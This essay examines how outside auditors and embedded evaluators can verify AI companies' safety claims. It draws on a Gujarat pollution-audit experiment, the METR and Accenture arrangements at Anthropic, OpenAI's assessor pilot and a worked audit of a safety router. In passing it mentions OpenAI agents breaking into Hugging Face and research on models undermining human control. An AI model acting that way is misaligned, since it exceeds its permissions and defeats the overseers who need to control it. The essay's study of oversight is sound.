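Some of these disclosures are easy to fake. A company can invent a list of alternatives afterwards or count errors in a way that flatters it, and unless outside evaluators check the figures, they may be little better than unsupported claims. Criteria and conditions for lifting a restriction are harder to fake because the company has to publish them before it knows the outcome. In December 2025, OpenAI said its cheap model now scored well enough on safety to make the router unnecessary for some users. That claim would have been more convincing if OpenAI had named the required score in September.

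If a hotel says in advance when it will end a safety measure, guests can judge its motive by whether it does. Suppose 100 hotels stop changing towels daily and promise to start again when the public health agency withdraws its advice. Safety was the real reason at 40 of them and a pretext at the other 60. When the agency withdraws the advice, 90% of the first group and 20% of the second keep their promise (these rates are invented). That makes 36 sincere hotels and 12 insincere ones, so the chance that a hotel was sincere rises from 40% to 75% if it resumes daily changes. Of the 52 hotels that don't, 4 were sincere, or about 8%.

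Mixed motives complicate this test. Hotel C needed both reasons to stop changing towels, so it would start again once the infection risk had gone, and guests would rightly believe that it had cared about infection. Hotel D would still not change towels, because the savings alone are enough reason for it, and guests would wrongly conclude that it had never cared about infection. Hotel D could avoid this by promising only what it intends to do, and by changing the card to say that its reason is now to save money.

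## What outside verification can and cannot establish

When a company publishes its own error rates, people still have to take its word for them. Third-party verification, in which an outside body checks the company's claims, can make those figures believable. It is less certain that verification can make the company's stated motive believable.

Suppose a hotel stops changing towels daily and says it did so to prevent infection. A health inspector can study whether guests and housekeepers infect each other during daily cleaning. The inspector can also estimate how much the policy reduces infections by comparing hotels that clean daily with hotels that don't, and can spot-check each floor to see whether housekeepers follow it. But none of these checks can establish why the hotel adopted the policy.

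Outsiders already make the first three kinds of check on AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems by attacking them, and found several new weaknesses. ChatGPT users worked out which model was answering them, which was an amateur check of whether OpenAI applied its safety router as described.

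To check why a company adopted a measure, a verifier needs the company's emails, drafts and minutes, and the chance to question the people who decided. Even that may not settle the question if the directors discussed safety and savings at the same meeting. Managers who expect an auditor to read their minutes will also write them with the auditor in mind.

Evaluators inside a company can learn about its decisions sooner than a court, which sees the records years later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that "embedded" evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and speak directly to employees. They could hear the argument for a safety measure before anyone knew outsiders would dispute it. However, their main job is to assess risk, and managers can still speak frankly where the evaluators can't hear them.

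### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A verifier who depends on the company may not report even simple facts truthfully. The most direct evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report by a certified auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

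The rules looked strict, since an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some measurements. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

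In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits, randomly assigning about half to a reformed system for two years and leaving the rest under the old one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
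| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineers remeasured a random 20% of readings |

The engineers came from independent colleges and arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' fees to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

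Late in the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to Duflo and colleagues.

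The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest reports would have had less effect if nobody had been ready to act on them.

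Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Roughly three in ten plants in each group also submitted no audit in a given year, a problem that better auditors couldn't fix. And the experiment covered only smoke and waste water, which engineers can remeasure in a way that they can't remeasure motives.

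### What makes a verifier independent

If a company chooses its own verifier, verifiers can win work by being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues point out that randomly rechecking verifiers' work doesn't fully solve this, because a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. Someone other than the company should choose the verifier, preferably in a way the company can't predict.

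The auditor's pay also has to come from someone other than the plant, and it has to cover the cost of the measurements, or the auditor will be tempted to invent them. But a generous fee achieves little without rechecks, since the auditor can take both the fee and a bribe from the plant. The parts of the reform probably worked better together than any of them would have alone.

Access matters as much as money. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters for the audit and switch them off afterwards. AI companies have a similar opportunity if outsiders see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business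 is evaluating AI models, so it would gain from more access, but its argument about timing seems right.

A verifier also needs the right to publish. This mattered less in Gujarat, where the reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Most AI evaluators have no such regulator to report to, so public criticism is often the only penalty an unfavorable report can bring. A company that can edit the report can soften that criticism.

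### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to what its own staff have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact sensitive details.

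The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

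Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This safety justification coincides with a commercial interest. If faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, keeping research methods secret makes people safer, and it also keeps those methods from competitors. The British parliamentary committee on business and science asked about the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give it the full report. She gave both reasons, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and a possible help to other developers. She also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

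The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator who read the same material in confidence might interpret it differently. Such a review would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, and could reveal a mistake without disclosing Anthropic's methods to its rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with the company and might be able to conduct one.

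METR's published work gives some reason to trust its independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also concluded that Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research might already have been crossed, which the company was unlikely to want publicized. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it published both its original review and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, so readers could see what had changed.

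By contrast, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that accountants with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

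Gyges goes too far when he says the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A company trying to do that would probably have picked an evaluator less willing to disagree with it in public. His point about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banks have on their premises, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, as Anthropic can remove METR. Even if Anthropic never threatens to do so, METR has to consider whether its next report will lead Anthropic to end its access.

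### The company that Anthropic pays

A month before it announced METR's access, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

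This resembles the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where the plant chose and paid its auditor. Accenture may be more careful than those auditors were, since a scandal could drive away clients in its other businesses. But it also has an unusually large stake in its relationship with Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, and says neither exists yet. But the researchers, not the government, raised the money for Gujarat's reformed audits, and an AI company could likewise pay into a fund that someone else controls.

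### OpenAI's four assessors

When Amodei promised to let evaluators in, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

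| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Comparable to an employee's, according to the announcement | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can redact but not veto | No standard for reporting at the time of the announcement | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

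NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments to the White House and didn't mention what Altman had said in September.

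Six people who spend four months on one narrow question may learn more about it than six people who are free to examine the whole company. The weakness of a narrow review is that the company has agreed in advance where the reviewers will look. Apollo Research can at least explain these limits publicly, which it calls an essential part of the agreement.

Money can also bias an evaluator against a company. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in the start-up Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover "cool off periods" and the disclosure of such conflicts. METR works with both companies, so losing access to one would hurt it less than it would hurt an evaluator with a single client.

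### Auditors before standards

Anthropic says that it and other AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But when it named Accenture in September, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Some evaluators may therefore start work before anyone has settled what a company must do to pass.

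The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's profits against accounting rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore confirm only that the company ran the tests it said it ran.

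OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body. If they fund it jointly, no single company could punish it for a harsh judgment by taking its money elsewhere. But all three might prefer standards that they already meet and smaller rivals can't, as the hotel chain did with its fire rules. A body whose members the companies don't appoint, even if they fund it, would avoid some of this bias. The 86% of Americans who supported independent safety standards in September probably didn't mean standards written by the companies.

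### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator working inside a company still depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't explain what the three had done. Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies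 on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. On that description, the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something the rules forbid disclosing, and a company can enforce a real rule only against people it wants to remove.

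As in Percy Green's case, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared equally sensitive material with a customer or an investor. If it kept them, its reason would look like a pretext. It would also help to know whether the investigation began with a leak or with a complaint about the researchers' opinions. OpenAI took on METR as an assessor five weeks later, which counts against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out altogether. But by then, refusing would have looked bad.

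The researchers also said they feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator, and may say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing the rule and an example of what breaks it, without discussing anyone's case.

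### How to audit a safety router

An auditor could narrow disputes like the one over whether ChatGPT's safety router protected users or saved money. Suppose a chatbot company answers 100 million messages a month, and its router moves 1 million of them from the ordinary model to a small, cautious one (these figures are invented). The company says this protects people in distress.

The auditor draws a random sample of 44,000 messages that the router moved, so that the company can't pick flattering ones. Clinicians read them and judge that about 2,000 came from people in danger, which is 4.5%, or about 45,000 of the million. To find out how many such people the router misses, the clinicians write 500 realistic conversations and send them from accounts that the company can't recognise. The router moves 450 of these, so it catches about 90%.

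The auditor then checks whether the router is more likely to move messages that are expensive to answer. Among harmless messages, 10,000 that the router moved would have cost 0.81 cents each on the ordinary model, and 10,000 that it left alone cost 0.80 cents each. A router built to save money would produce a much larger gap.

The auditor next tests the effect on users by replaying the 2,000 messages to three models, including a large one that the company could have used. The clinicians mark harmful replies without knowing which model wrote them. A live experiment would give clearer results, but it would be cruel to leave half the people in danger with the ordinary model.

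| Model | Harmful replies out of 2,000 | Harmful replies a month | Cost of one answer | Cost a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 120 | 2,700 | 0.8 cents | $8,000 |
| Small and cautious | 60 | 1,350 | 0.3 cents | $3,000 |
| Large | 20 | 450 | 1.6 cents | $16,000 |

The monthly columns apply these rates to the 45,000 messages from people in danger and these costs to all 1 million moved messages. Moving the messages to the small model prevents 1,350 harmful replies and saves $5,000 a month. That saving is about 0.6% of the $800,000 it would cost to answer all 100 million messages on the ordinary model, which seems too small to explain why the company built the router.

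The choice of the small model is harder to defend. The large one would prevent another 900 harmful replies a month for an extra $13,000, or about $14 each. A company that built a router for safety should have a good reason for refusing to pay that.

At this point the auditor has to ask for records. An engineer's test from before the launch might show that the large model took 40 seconds to answer and that many people in distress gave up waiting. Or a memo might show that the finance team rejected the large model as over budget. In that case, savings decided which model the company used but not whether it built the router. If nobody wrote anything down, the auditor can report that the company chose a less protective model, but not why.

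Even a thorough audit of a system like ChatGPT's router may not show whether the company acted out of concern for users or fear of lawsuits. The best evidence might be the advice of the company's lawyers, but the company has good reason to withhold it, because it can lose the right to keep that advice out of court by showing it to an outsider. Outside auditors would also have to read thousands of private messages from distressed people. The company could remove names first, but it might also cite privacy to refuse the audit, and someone would then have to judge whether that was a pretext.

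### What a certificate is worth

Most people will never read an audit and will at best see a line saying that the company passed. How much that line should change their minds depends on how often a bad company would also pass.

Passing a weak audit can be very little evidence of compliance. In Gujarat, auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants for particulate matter, but only 41 met the limit. Even if all 41 passed, only about 44% of the passing plants met the limit. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant met the limit by at most three percentage points, from 41% to 44%.

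A weak certificate can be a bad sign if the companies that most need one are the most eager to get it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without privacy seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised.

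Edelman measured how trustworthy the sites were, not how much visitors trusted them, but companies would be unlikely to pay for a seal they thought visitors ignored. It is still unclear how much an auditor's approval would change people's opinion of an AI company, or whether they would distinguish six evaluators with an employee's access from a six-week review. Researchers could survey people about the same company with no audit, with an audit by a firm it pays, and with an audit by a firm somebody else assigns, asking each time how much they believe its safety claims.

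People may also assume a certificate covers more than the auditor checked. A guest who sees "independently inspected" beside the towel card could easily take it as proof that the hotel changed its policy because of infection, when the inspector only confirmed that housekeepers stay out of the rooms. The hotel could prevent this by printing what the inspector checked, who paid, and that nobody examined its reasons for changing the policy.
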